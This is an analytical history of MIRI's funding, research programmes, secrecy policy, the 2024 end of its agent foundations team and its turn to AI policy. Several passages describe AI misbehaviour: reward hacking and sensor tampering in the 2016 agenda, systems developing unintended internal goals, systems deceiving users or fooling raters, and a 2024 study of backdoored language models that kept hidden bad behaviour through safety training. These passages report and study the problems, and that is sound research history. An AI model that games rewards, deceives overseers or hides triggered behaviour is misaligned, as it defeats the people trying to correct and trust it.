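| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | MIRI's early work on alignment, the value of varied approaches, and doubts about the funder's own assessment |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive outside review of logical induction, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends for programmers and others considering a move into AI safety |
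| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with the amount set by committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with the amount set by committee |

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI rose after the critical reviews, from $500,000 for the first year to nearly nine times as much a year in 2020 and 2021. Much of the later increase came from growth in MIRI's planned spending. The 2017 grant was meant to cover half of a budget of about $2.5 million a year. By 2020 the budget was about $7.3 million a year, judging by the grant figures, while Open Philanthropy's share had risen only to 60%. That share was still above Open Philanthropy's usual limit, which its explanation of the 2020 grant did not mention.

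The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on risks to human survival, reduced its support for MIRI from $600,000 in 2019 to $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had expected.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy's page about the 2019 grant still listed the 2020 award as its latest grant to MIRI, though that list is incomplete and omits even the 2016 grant. According to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*, another $50,000 passed through MIRI in November 2020 to AI Impacts, a project on strategic questions about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had earlier sent the project $100,000 in the same way, and neither sum paid for MIRI's own research. MIRI said that its new grants in 2020 had put it in "an unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team.

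## 2017 to 2020: MIRI's undisclosed research programme and its end

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme that it kept private and that the 2016 reviewers had never seen. The programme was MIRI's largest research effort when Open Philanthropy made its biggest grant to MIRI in February 2020. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. It was separate from agent foundations and from a 2016 machine learning agenda, which began at different times and ended differently, though people often confuse it with them.

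| Programme | Begun | Published? | Position at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2014 agenda | Partly | Continuing |
| Machine learning agenda | 2016 | Yes | Much reduced since 2017 |
| "New research directions" | 2017 | No | Scaled back as largely a failure |

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) covered how to give a system the right goals and how to make it tolerate its designers' mistakes, the two parts of MIRI's original plan outside HRAD. In one of its examples, a team asks an advanced machine learning system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team would welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not a plan to build so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere. Simple objectives written to rule out drastic plans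 usually turn out to reward something else nobody wanted.

One of the agenda's eight problems was how to make a system detect ambiguity in its training data. In an old story, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did well, but only by judging brightness, because every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. A better system would notice that it had never seen an American tank in sunshine and ask a person to label one. Researchers in active learning already had methods for this, in which the system keeps every rule that fits its data, finds a photograph on which those rules disagree, and asks for the correct label. But the guarantees for these methods usually assume that the possible rules are very simple or that new photographs come from the same source as the old ones. The second assumption fails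 if the Soviets learn about the network and start disguising their tanks.

Taylor and colleagues also wanted much stronger guarantees than machine learning usually offers. For example, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that includes the right one about 95% of the time, whereas they wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes at all after a certain period.

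Other problems concerned how to define a goal. Developers who want a system to put a strawberry in a room, for example, have to define that goal so that the system can't meet it by tricking its own sensors. Taylor and colleagues warned that a program trained to raise its score in a video game may find a glitch instead of playing well, and that a more capable program will be better at finding one. Developers later found the same fault in language models trained for reward, so this part of the agenda addressed a real problem.

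### Why MIRI set the agenda aside

In *2017 in Review* (2018), MIRI still called these problems highly important, but said it had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research and had reduced its work on them. It had also lost some of the people doing that work. MIRI had assigned Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch to the agenda in May 2016, but announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that four other full-time researchers had joined. MIRI did not say whether the two left because the problems were hard, or whether their departure made the problems seem harder.

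Interest in the machine learning agenda had probably begun to fade before the departures. Most of the agenda came under two headings, tolerating mistakes and specifying goals. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI rated its 2016 progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), giving itself 1 for tolerating mistakes and 2 for specifying goals. Soares had predicted 3 for each. In March 2017 he predicted 1 for each for 2017, though his forecasts also reflected how many hours MIRI expected to spend. By then Taylor was working with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a different problem, whether an ideal predictor like Solomonoff's could give rise to agents with goals of their own.

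The agenda had always been mainly the project of the researchers who wrote it, so it is not surprising that it faded when they left. In a 2016 question session, MIRI's director described the agenda as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives, not as a change of strategy.

MIRI's senior staff had also come to think that advanced AI was more likely to arrive early, but this doesn't explain the decision. They changed their view partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without any major new idea. They had no consensus on timing, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build AGI by 2035. They also thought that if AGI came sooner, it was more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems. MIRI had written the 2016 agenda for that case, so the new view should have made the agenda more valuable.

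Open Philanthropy had said that impressive results from this agenda might justify renewing its support, but MIRI won the larger grant in 2017 partly because of logical induction. In the donor guide *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2017), the writer considered the turn towards machine learning a mistake and was relieved that most of MIRI's published work was still agent foundations.

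### What MIRI disclosed of the new programme

In spring 2017 MIRI said it would explore new directions and keep the work private until at least late that year. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) said it wanted to hire about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It warned donors that in an experimental programme "most things tried don't work".

Nate Soares (2018) gave the fullest account of the research in *2018 Update*, a post he wrote with other MIRI staff. The main aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to slightly reduce its errors. The network may work very well without anyone having chosen how it works. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things, such as ice cream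 and birth control. He feared that training might likewise produce a system whose internal goals differ from the goal it was trained on. MIRI wanted a method as general as gradient descent that produced systems people could understand and direct.

Soares said MIRI hoped to make parts of a system's thinking transparent without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. A related aim was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with strong links to mathematical logic. Soares did not expect the methods to compete with ordinary machine learning, and said they would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon".

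Good engineers from many backgrounds could also contribute to the new programme, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician who shared MIRI's taste in problems. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth due to start in February (MIRI 2019).

### What MIRI meant by "deconfusion"

Soares said that both the new programme and agent foundations aimed at deconfusion, which he defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 is 0. Such questions confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but students today can avoid that confusion by learning the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed.

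Soares thought AI researchers were similarly confused about what it means for a machine to reason about the real world. A Go program reasons only about a board, which is one reason nobody expects it to take over the world. A hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits reasons about the real world, though mistakenly. Soares could not say exactly what the difference was, and he thought such confusions kept people from stating the alignment problem precisely.

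On this view, logical induction mattered mainly because, a few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. Its theorems mattered less. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

Cantor's work on infinity shows that people can make real progress by resolving a confusion, but they cannot easily tell whether they have resolved it or replaced it with another. Other mathematicians could test Cantor's concepts by using them in proofs. Soares admitted that the evidence for MIRI's progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. This made outside readers especially useful, but MIRI had just decided to share less of its work with them.

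### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. It had been moving toward this policy since early 2017.

MIRI kept its research private partly because publishing it might help people build powerful AI sooner. Soares explained this danger by comparing two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by calculating a lower and an upper limit. Given a number between 2 and 3, it might give 1.41 and 1.74 as the limits for the square root. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so anyone who discovered it could publish it safely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment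 might resemble either one, and that MIRI could not know which in advance. He acknowledged that the danger was smaller if AGI was already close, since a new theory would have little time to influence its development. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

The worry was also hindering research. Soares and others at MIRI noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not had time to examine. They found they could think more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares also wanted to spend less time writing for outsiders.

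Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's records of his electrical experiments, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the records and wait for the equations. But by Soares's account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. Under MIRI's policy, someone outside the institute who could do the same with its research would have had no notes to read, and Soares could only suggest that such people get in touch or apply for a job.

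Soares acknowledged that under the policy MIRI would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit and give donors less evidence about whether its work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and he expected to face most of them in full. He thought MIRI could now accept them because it was less short of money and no longer saw outreach as its main strength. In 2017 it had raised $5.85 million, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency, which was more than two and a half times its 2016 total. Open Philanthropy had provided only about a fifth of the 2017 money, so MIRI depended less than before on persuading one careful funder.

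### Objections to the policy

The most serious objection was that nobody outside MIRI could evaluate the work. The donor guide had raised a milder version in December 2017, a year before the policy. MIRI had told the guide's writer that some of its main achievements that year were posts on its own research forum, which readers could at least dispute, unlike undisclosed research. The writer wanted finished papers, because unfinished work was "extremely hard for outsiders to evaluate", which was bad for funders and for people hoping to enter the field. Judged by papers, 2017 looked weaker than 2016, but counting the posts might suggest that MIRI was speeding up.

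Soares in effect answered that MIRI could bear the cost. That is a fair answer to someone worried about MIRI's budget, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to contribute. MIRI had a better answer in 2016, when it let Dewey and Christiano review logical induction in confidence. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its 2019 and 2020 grants mention no similar review of the new programme, so the public cannot tell whether anyone independent examined it. The policy also made it much harder for MIRI to make the stronger, more easily evaluated case for its research that Open Philanthropy had requested in 2016, at least for the work MIRI now cared about most.

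Readers raised other problems in the comments under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the update. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad way to build a research field but made sense for an organisation that cared only about research progress. David Manheim agreed that separating private thoughts from public ones has a real drawback. He said biosecurity researchers have the same problem, because discussing how to prevent an attack can give attackers ideas.

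Donald Hobson worried about people who might join MIRI in five years. They learned the subject by reading MIRI's work, and he thought even rough notes would help them. MIRI hoped that workshops, internships and its summer programme would make up for some of the lost contact, though these could reach far fewer people than a website. A doctoral student with the username TurnTrout expected to waste time rediscovering things MIRI already knew. He was planning a dissertation on low-impact AI and mild optimization, both topics from the agenda that MIRI had set aside.

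Two other commenters criticised the research itself. One thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a function and an agent's efforts to change the world to suit its preferences. Charlie Steiner doubted that replacing neural networks would make AI much easier to understand, since any program that recognises cats has to be complicated. MIRI may have had good replies to both, but it could not answer Steiner fully without describing its method.

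### What agent foundations published meanwhile

MIRI continued to publish some of its agent foundations research. In 2017 Garrabrant sorted the research problems into four groups, and the next year he and Abram Demski introduced them in *Embedded Agency*. An embedded agent is part of a world larger than itself, has to reason about itself, and has parts that may work against each other. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, as a player is outside a video game.

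| Group | Earlier problems it covers | MIRI's rating of its progress in 2015, 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 |
| Embedded world-models | Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5, 5, 2 |
| Robust delegation | Mostly Vingean reflection, tolerating mistakes and specifying goals | 3, 4, 4 |
| Subsystem alignment | New | No rating |

These ratings are MIRI's own, and they leave out research it did not expect to publish soon. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), MIRI pointed out that the new groups made its past forecasts look better than they were. One group combines Vingean reflection with tolerating mistakes, which hides two errors in Soares's predictions for 2016. He had predicted 1 for Vingean reflection, which MIRI later rated 4, and 3 for tolerating mistakes, which it rated 1.

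The new group, subsystem alignment, concerns the danger that a system will create internal processes with goals nobody intended. For example, some of the programs that Solomonoff's predictor considers might contain agents that predict accurately only while doing so serves their own goals. Soares had a similar worry about gradient descent, so the problem matters for neural networks too. It is therefore more clearly connected to the AI people were building than are the formal proof problems that the 2016 advisers had questioned.

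In its fundraiser, MIRI (2018) expected two forthcoming papers to be more important than its other recent results. One, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others, was on the alignment of a system's internal goals. The other was by Soares, who said that while working on the undisclosed programme he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting a successor. He promised that the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Outsiders could not check his claim about this problem, one of the four on the original HRAD agenda, until the paper was out.

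In 2020 MIRI considered two new frameworks its most interesting public work. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation, rather than as fixed. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when none of the available hypotheses is exactly right. An adviser had raised a version of this problem in a 2016 review of the online learning paper, though MIRI did not connect the new work with that review.

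### What MIRI said had failed

At the end of 2019 MIRI described its progress on the undisclosed programme as steady but said the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), it announced a change of strategy. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about, an attempt to build new, practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Two years earlier, he had written that none of them expected the research to die soon.

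Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI gave up partly because it thought the work was moving too slowly to succeed before AGI arrived. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), it said that it had made less concrete progress than it expected.

MIRI did not describe what it had tried, so outsiders could not tell whether the programme failed because the theory was wrong or because MIRI carried it out badly. Other researchers should avoid the theory in the first case, but might succeed with it in the second. Outsiders had been unable to help with the programme because of the secrecy, and for the same reason they could not learn much from its failure.

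Some staff left because the new direction did not suit their skills, and others moved to different experiments. Some tried to rescue the programme, since many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. MIRI had not chosen a replacement. It might support a wider range of approaches, explore before committing to a new one, or adapt some of the old ideas. It remained pessimistic about most other proposals for aligning AI and expected its next projects to differ from those popular elsewhere.

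Many of the researchers had spent the pandemic living and working together in rural areas, and MIRI thought this had helped them test ideas and change direction faster. MIRI had spent slightly over $7.4 million that year. It held no formal winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors.

This announcement also included a long list of that year's work on agent foundations, which MIRI continued until 2024. It then eliminated the team, according to Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read papers on logical uncertainty and on how a system can trust its own proofs. They never saw the plans to replace gradient descent, so the failure of that programme is not evidence that they were right about the papers they read. They might well have been sceptical of those plans too. Soares had said that anyone unexcited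 by logical induction would probably be unexcited by the new work, and a method meant to replace gradient descent had even less to offer if deep learning reached advanced AI first.

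## 2021 to 2026: the end of the agent foundations team and the turn to policy

After giving up its undisclosed programme at the end of 2020, MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan. It still supported agent foundations and what remained of that programme, but on a smaller scale. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2025). Soares and Yudkowsky found no new research direction they wanted to lead and began explaining in public why they expected alignment research to fail.

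### Why MIRI expected technical work to come too late

MIRI had justified its research by working backwards from a good outcome, in which a careful project built a limited AI system before anyone built a dangerous one. The limited system could do little beyond a few engineering tasks that would end the immediate danger. Its developers would have to know which problem each part of the system was solving, which would be possible only if they had chosen a kind of AI that people could understand. MIRI hoped its theory would help them choose.

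In 2022 a member of MIRI's staff wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think the research, though still producing results, was moving too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. Neither of them had reviewed this account. MIRI's forecasts had also changed. In 2017 its senior staff saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build AGI by 2035. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who expected it to take 52. With the shorter median forecast, research that needed until 2035 to pay off was no longer a reasonable bet.

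In November 2021 MIRI began publishing long conversations between its leaders and other researchers, including Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano. In one discussion, Yudkowsky said he did not "see a way out through hard work alone". He and Christiano argued mostly about how suddenly AI would improve, a question some of Dewey's readers had thought decisive in 2017. Christiano expected fairly steady progress, with weaker systems changing the world before anyone built one that could overpower people. Yudkowsky expected a sharper jump and much less chance to practise.

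Yudkowsky set out his reasons in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a list of about forty obstacles. His central argument was that developers can safely train and test a system only while it is too weak to kill them, but they need it to behave well once it is strong enough to kill them, in situations unlike any in its training. If it misbehaves then, nobody gets a second attempt. He wrote in a comment that year that more human feedback would not solve this, because "human raters can be fooled or disassembled".

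This is close to Karnofsky's 2012 objection to relying on untested designs, which Yudkowsky had disputed. Yudkowsky was now nearly as pessimistic, but Karnofsky had wanted people to find ways to keep testing, while Yudkowsky thought the most important test was impossible. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if AI improves suddenly or if a system can hide its aims. If progress is gradual, developers could learn something from failures that are serious but not fatal.

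MIRI did not want everyone else to stop. The same member of staff said that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing, and hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches. But MIRI thought that most of the field was assuming away the hardest parts of the problem. Yudkowsky made MIRI's message harder to understand on 1 April 2022, when he announced a strategy called "Death with Dignity" in a tone that left readers unsure how much of it was a joke. Even someone who later defended MIRI's honesty called the post "needlessly confusing".

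### New leaders and new priorities

In February 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, began taking over from Soares as its head, officially replacing him in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. The three disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each a budget to fund his own choices. In the announcement, MIRI (2023) said that technical research was no longer its top priority. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and he had seen few hopeful paths, but that growing public awareness of AI had opened new ones.

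He was referring partly to the response to Yudkowsky's March 2023 *TIME* article, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing, according to *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024). Gretta Duleba, who helped edit the article and later ran MIRI's communications, called the airstrike wording a mistake because MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it.

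MIRI had previously been wary of publicity. Duleba had heard that for a long time the prevailing view at MIRI was that talking about how powerful AI could become would only make others build it faster. MIRI had also expected the public to react like people in technology, who often dismissed its arguments. Duleba found the general public much more receptive, especially now that anyone could try GPT-4.

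In January 2024 Bourgon published a strategy update with three objectives:

1. Policy: make it likelier that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it secure.
2. Communications: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
3. Research: continue some technical alignment work, and do research that supports the other two objectives.

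Bourgon gave two main reasons for this order. First, MIRI had become, in Stewart's words, "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time", partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, it had become more hopeful about governments. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

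Bourgon still thought policy was "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. MIRI was comparing small chances, and small changes in its guesses could have reversed the ranking. A funder would have found this comparison even harder to check than the value of a theorem. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later.

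One contributor to the update disagreed with the choice because they thought research was MIRI's real advantage. They wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. They expected more from persuading AI companies and building academic agreement than from regulation in the next one to three years. Most readers who commented on the EA Forum welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

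### The team leaves

In April 2024 MIRI still described itself as supporting several technical research programmes. On 14 June MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

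MIRI's senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's charitable status but have its own restricted funds, as AI Impacts did. They decided against both. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work over the years" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges.

MIRI's announcement named only Garrabrant, and Abram Demski identified himself as another member. An old staff page, *Our Team*, which was still online after the departure, lists five full-time researchers on these subjects. By spring 2026, three of them were no longer listed on MIRI's newer page, *Team*.

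| Researcher | Part in the agenda | On MIRI's staff list in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | First author of *Inductive Coherence*, the online learning paper and *Logical Induction* | No |
| Abram Demski | Co-author of *Inductive Coherence* and *Embedded Agency* | No |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Co-author of *Logical Induction* | No |
| Benya Fallenstein | Co-author of the 2014 agenda and *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Yes |
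| Sam Eisenstat | Logical uncertainty and decision theory | Yes |

MIRI closed the programme but did not part with everyone who had worked on it. In late 2025 it was still supporting what it called "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

#### Whether lack of time explains the decision

A reader commenting on MIRI's (2024) announcement on LessWrong asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would drop research that a pause would give people time to finish. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations" to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was good that the research existed, and he expected MIRI to sponsor more alignment research in other directions.

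The reader had found a gap in MIRI's stated reason. Slow theoretical work is a poor bet if AGI is a few years away and nobody stops it, but its slowness matters much less if governments halt AI for decades. Bensinger's answer suggests that the leaders also doubted this particular research, whatever the deadline. Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason to discount it, because they thought people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting alignment, for example by copying human minds into computers. But the reader had anticipated this and pointed out that smarter successors would still benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

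#### What Demski said

When Demski wrote about the decision in August 2024, he had been out of work for a little over a month. The discussions leading to it had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Since then he had been applying for grants and jobs without success. He set up a page where readers could pay him monthly, but one reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to earn a salary.

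In his post, Demski criticised MIRI's secrecy, though he did not argue with the decision. Highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The idea at MIRI had always been that "something would happen" if its researchers found something good enough, but he had never known what. He thought private research was significantly slower because it got less feedback, and noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He still thought some research should stay secret, mainly work that could make AI dangerously capable, but he planned to make his own more open. Soares had expected secrecy to reduce the feedback MIRI received, and Demski's account is evidence that this was a serious loss for at least one of the researchers.

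### What MIRI does now

By 2026 most of MIRI's staff worked on communications or governance. Of the 26 people on its staff list that spring, ten worked in communications, writing or outreach, and four were technical governance researchers. Four others, including Eisenstat and Fallenstein, had general research titles. MIRI now says that its long effort to get the alignment problem solved "failed to prevent the current emergency".

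#### The book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than it earned from sales. MIRI acknowledged that journalists' reactions were often polarised. One of the book's main ideas is that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Soares had made the same complaint about gradient descent in 2018, when MIRI was still trying to build an alternative.

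MIRI reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but thought it was too early to judge the book's overall effect. It wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked. That was a sensible response to the difficulty of judging its work's effect, a difficulty it had also had with its mathematics. A reader commenting on the EA Forum version of MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI 2025) said it was reasonable to ask why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations and to expect concrete answers.

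#### Technical governance

Lisa Thiergart founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024 and has since stepped down as its lead, according to MIRI. The team studies whether governments could monitor the computing power needed for advanced AI, and what an international halt would involve. In 2025 it helped write a draft treaty for the book's website, then expanded it into a longer draft agreement. It also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a team member spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about ways to verify an agreement. In 2026 MIRI was also publishing policy memos, including a collection of Chinese statements in favour of cooperation on AI, and had started a news service called AI StopWatch.

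Soares described the basic plan in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). Training the most advanced systems takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. He wants the United States and China to treat those chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone. The plan depends on training continuing to need so many chips, because inspectors would have much more trouble finding the chips if developers needed far fewer.

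Soares compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%. He wants companies to stop training general-purpose systems and research to move to narrower uses, such as cancer research and self-driving cars. Mint contrasts his figure with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of about 10% and the "more than 10%" of Evan Hubinger, now a researcher at Anthropic.

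#### Money

MIRI had planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024 but found that it already had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). A year later, it expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left. Its central estimate for its 2026 budget was $8 million, so it set out to raise $6 million to bring its reserves back to two years' spending.

The fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together about 57% of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of Good Ventures, gave $10 million. Good Ventures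 had supplied the money for Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI.

These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI, and it came when MIRI was doing very little of the research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. MIRI did not report his reasons, so the gift is not evidence that he endorsed agent foundations or thought MIRI was right to drop it.

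### Agent foundations outside MIRI

The researchers who left did not move together to one new institution. A LessWrong commenter who advised them at first thought MIRI's decision was really bad and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off in an institution that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas. But the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common programme.

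Several of them applied for money through a new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), but got relatively little, so people mostly went on applying individually. One grant to AFFINE in 2025 was for $79,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*. It came from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported MIRI. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI was more than a hundred times as large. AFFINE has also run a seminar on the field. In Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, the organisers sought money to prepare a second seminar and a longer fellowship, and hoped eventually to start several research organisations.

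*Steve Petersen seeking funding* asks for a still smaller sum, $12,000 a semester, so that Petersen, a philosopher, can teach less and work on AI safety. He has a theory of abstraction, a subject that also matters to Eisenstat and to John Wentworth, an independent researcher.

#### What the research looks like

Demski's own programme, which he calls tiling agents, continues the work on Vingean reflection. He wants to know when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep a particular property, such as one that makes it safe, even if it changes almost everything else. He hopes the answer will also show when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

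Vanessa Kosoy, formerly a MIRI research associate, has worked on how an AI system could learn what people want without being able to cheat. A system that aims for its users' approval could get it by deceiving or replacing them. In Kosoy's 2022 proposal, the system instead looks at which programs the physical world was running before anyone switched the system on. Some of those programs, including human minds, behave like agents, and an agent's program roughly determines what it wants. The system cannot change which programs were running before it started, so harming people would not change its goal. A person's program also determines what they would choose in new situations, which their past behaviour alone does not.

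Yudkowsky thought that extracting human preferences about unfamiliar outcomes was still far harder than training a system to accept correction. Kosoy's proposal also needs a precise account of what it means for the world to "run" a program and for a program to be an agent. Kosoy's theory supplies definitions, with caveats. It also makes the large assumption that people have approximately well-defined preferences.

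In 2021, while still at MIRI, Garrabrant published finite factored sets, a way to work out which of two things came first from statistics alone. Suppose a sender transmits bits, 70% of them 1s, down a noisy line that flips one bit in ten at random. Someone given a long list of the sent and received bits in two unlabeled columns can still look at how often the columns differ.

| Bit | Chance that the two columns differ |
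|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 10% |
| Sent 1 | 10% |
| Received 0 | 20.6% |
| Received 1 | 4.5% |

The variable $D$, which indicates whether the sent bit $X$ and the received bit $Y$ differ, is independent of $X$ but not of $Y$. Garrabrant supposes that a set of independent choices determines everything, and he defines the history of a variable as the smallest set of those choices that determines it. Independent variables have histories with no choices in common.

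Anyone who knows $Y$ and $D$ can work out $X$, so every choice in the history of $X$ is in the history of $Y$ or $D$. Because $X$ and $D$ are independent, their histories share no choices, so the whole history of $X$ is in the history of $Y$. By the same reasoning, the history of $Y$ also contains that of $D$. $Y$ therefore depends on everything $X$ depends on and on something more, which is what Garrabrant means by saying that $X$ comes first. The method has to assume that the independence is not a coincidence. If the sender used 0 and 1 equally often, $D$ would be independent of both columns and this method could not distinguish them.

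#### Whether anyone has used it

No developer is widely known to have used this mathematics to make a current AI system safer. Dewey made the same complaint about complete theories of reasoning in 2017, and AI systems have since become much more capable without this mathematics. Kosoy's proposal, for example, requires a machine that can identify the programs running in the physical world, and nobody knows how to make a language model do that reliably.

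Hubinger and Garrabrant worked on the idea that has spread most widely, that training may give a system goals of its own. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a certain cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment tested a concern that MIRI's researchers had helped to formulate, but it used none of the mathematics that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read.

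## Whether outside criticism caused the change

MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024, seven years and nine months after Open Philanthropy published an unfavourable review of that research. MIRI may have changed course for reasons other than the criticism, and each possible reason would have left different evidence. The critics could still take the closure as a late admission that they had been right.

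| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The critics persuaded MIRI | Cuts soon after the reviews, the critics' arguments among the stated reasons, and a move toward the research they preferred |
| Funders' doubts limited MIRI | Less money after 2016, and cuts that follow a shortfall |
| The research stalled | Missed forecasts and admissions of failure, each followed by a new plan |
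| AI advanced faster than MIRI expected | Shorter forecasts before each change, however well the research was going |
| Key researchers left | Programmes that shrink after the departures |

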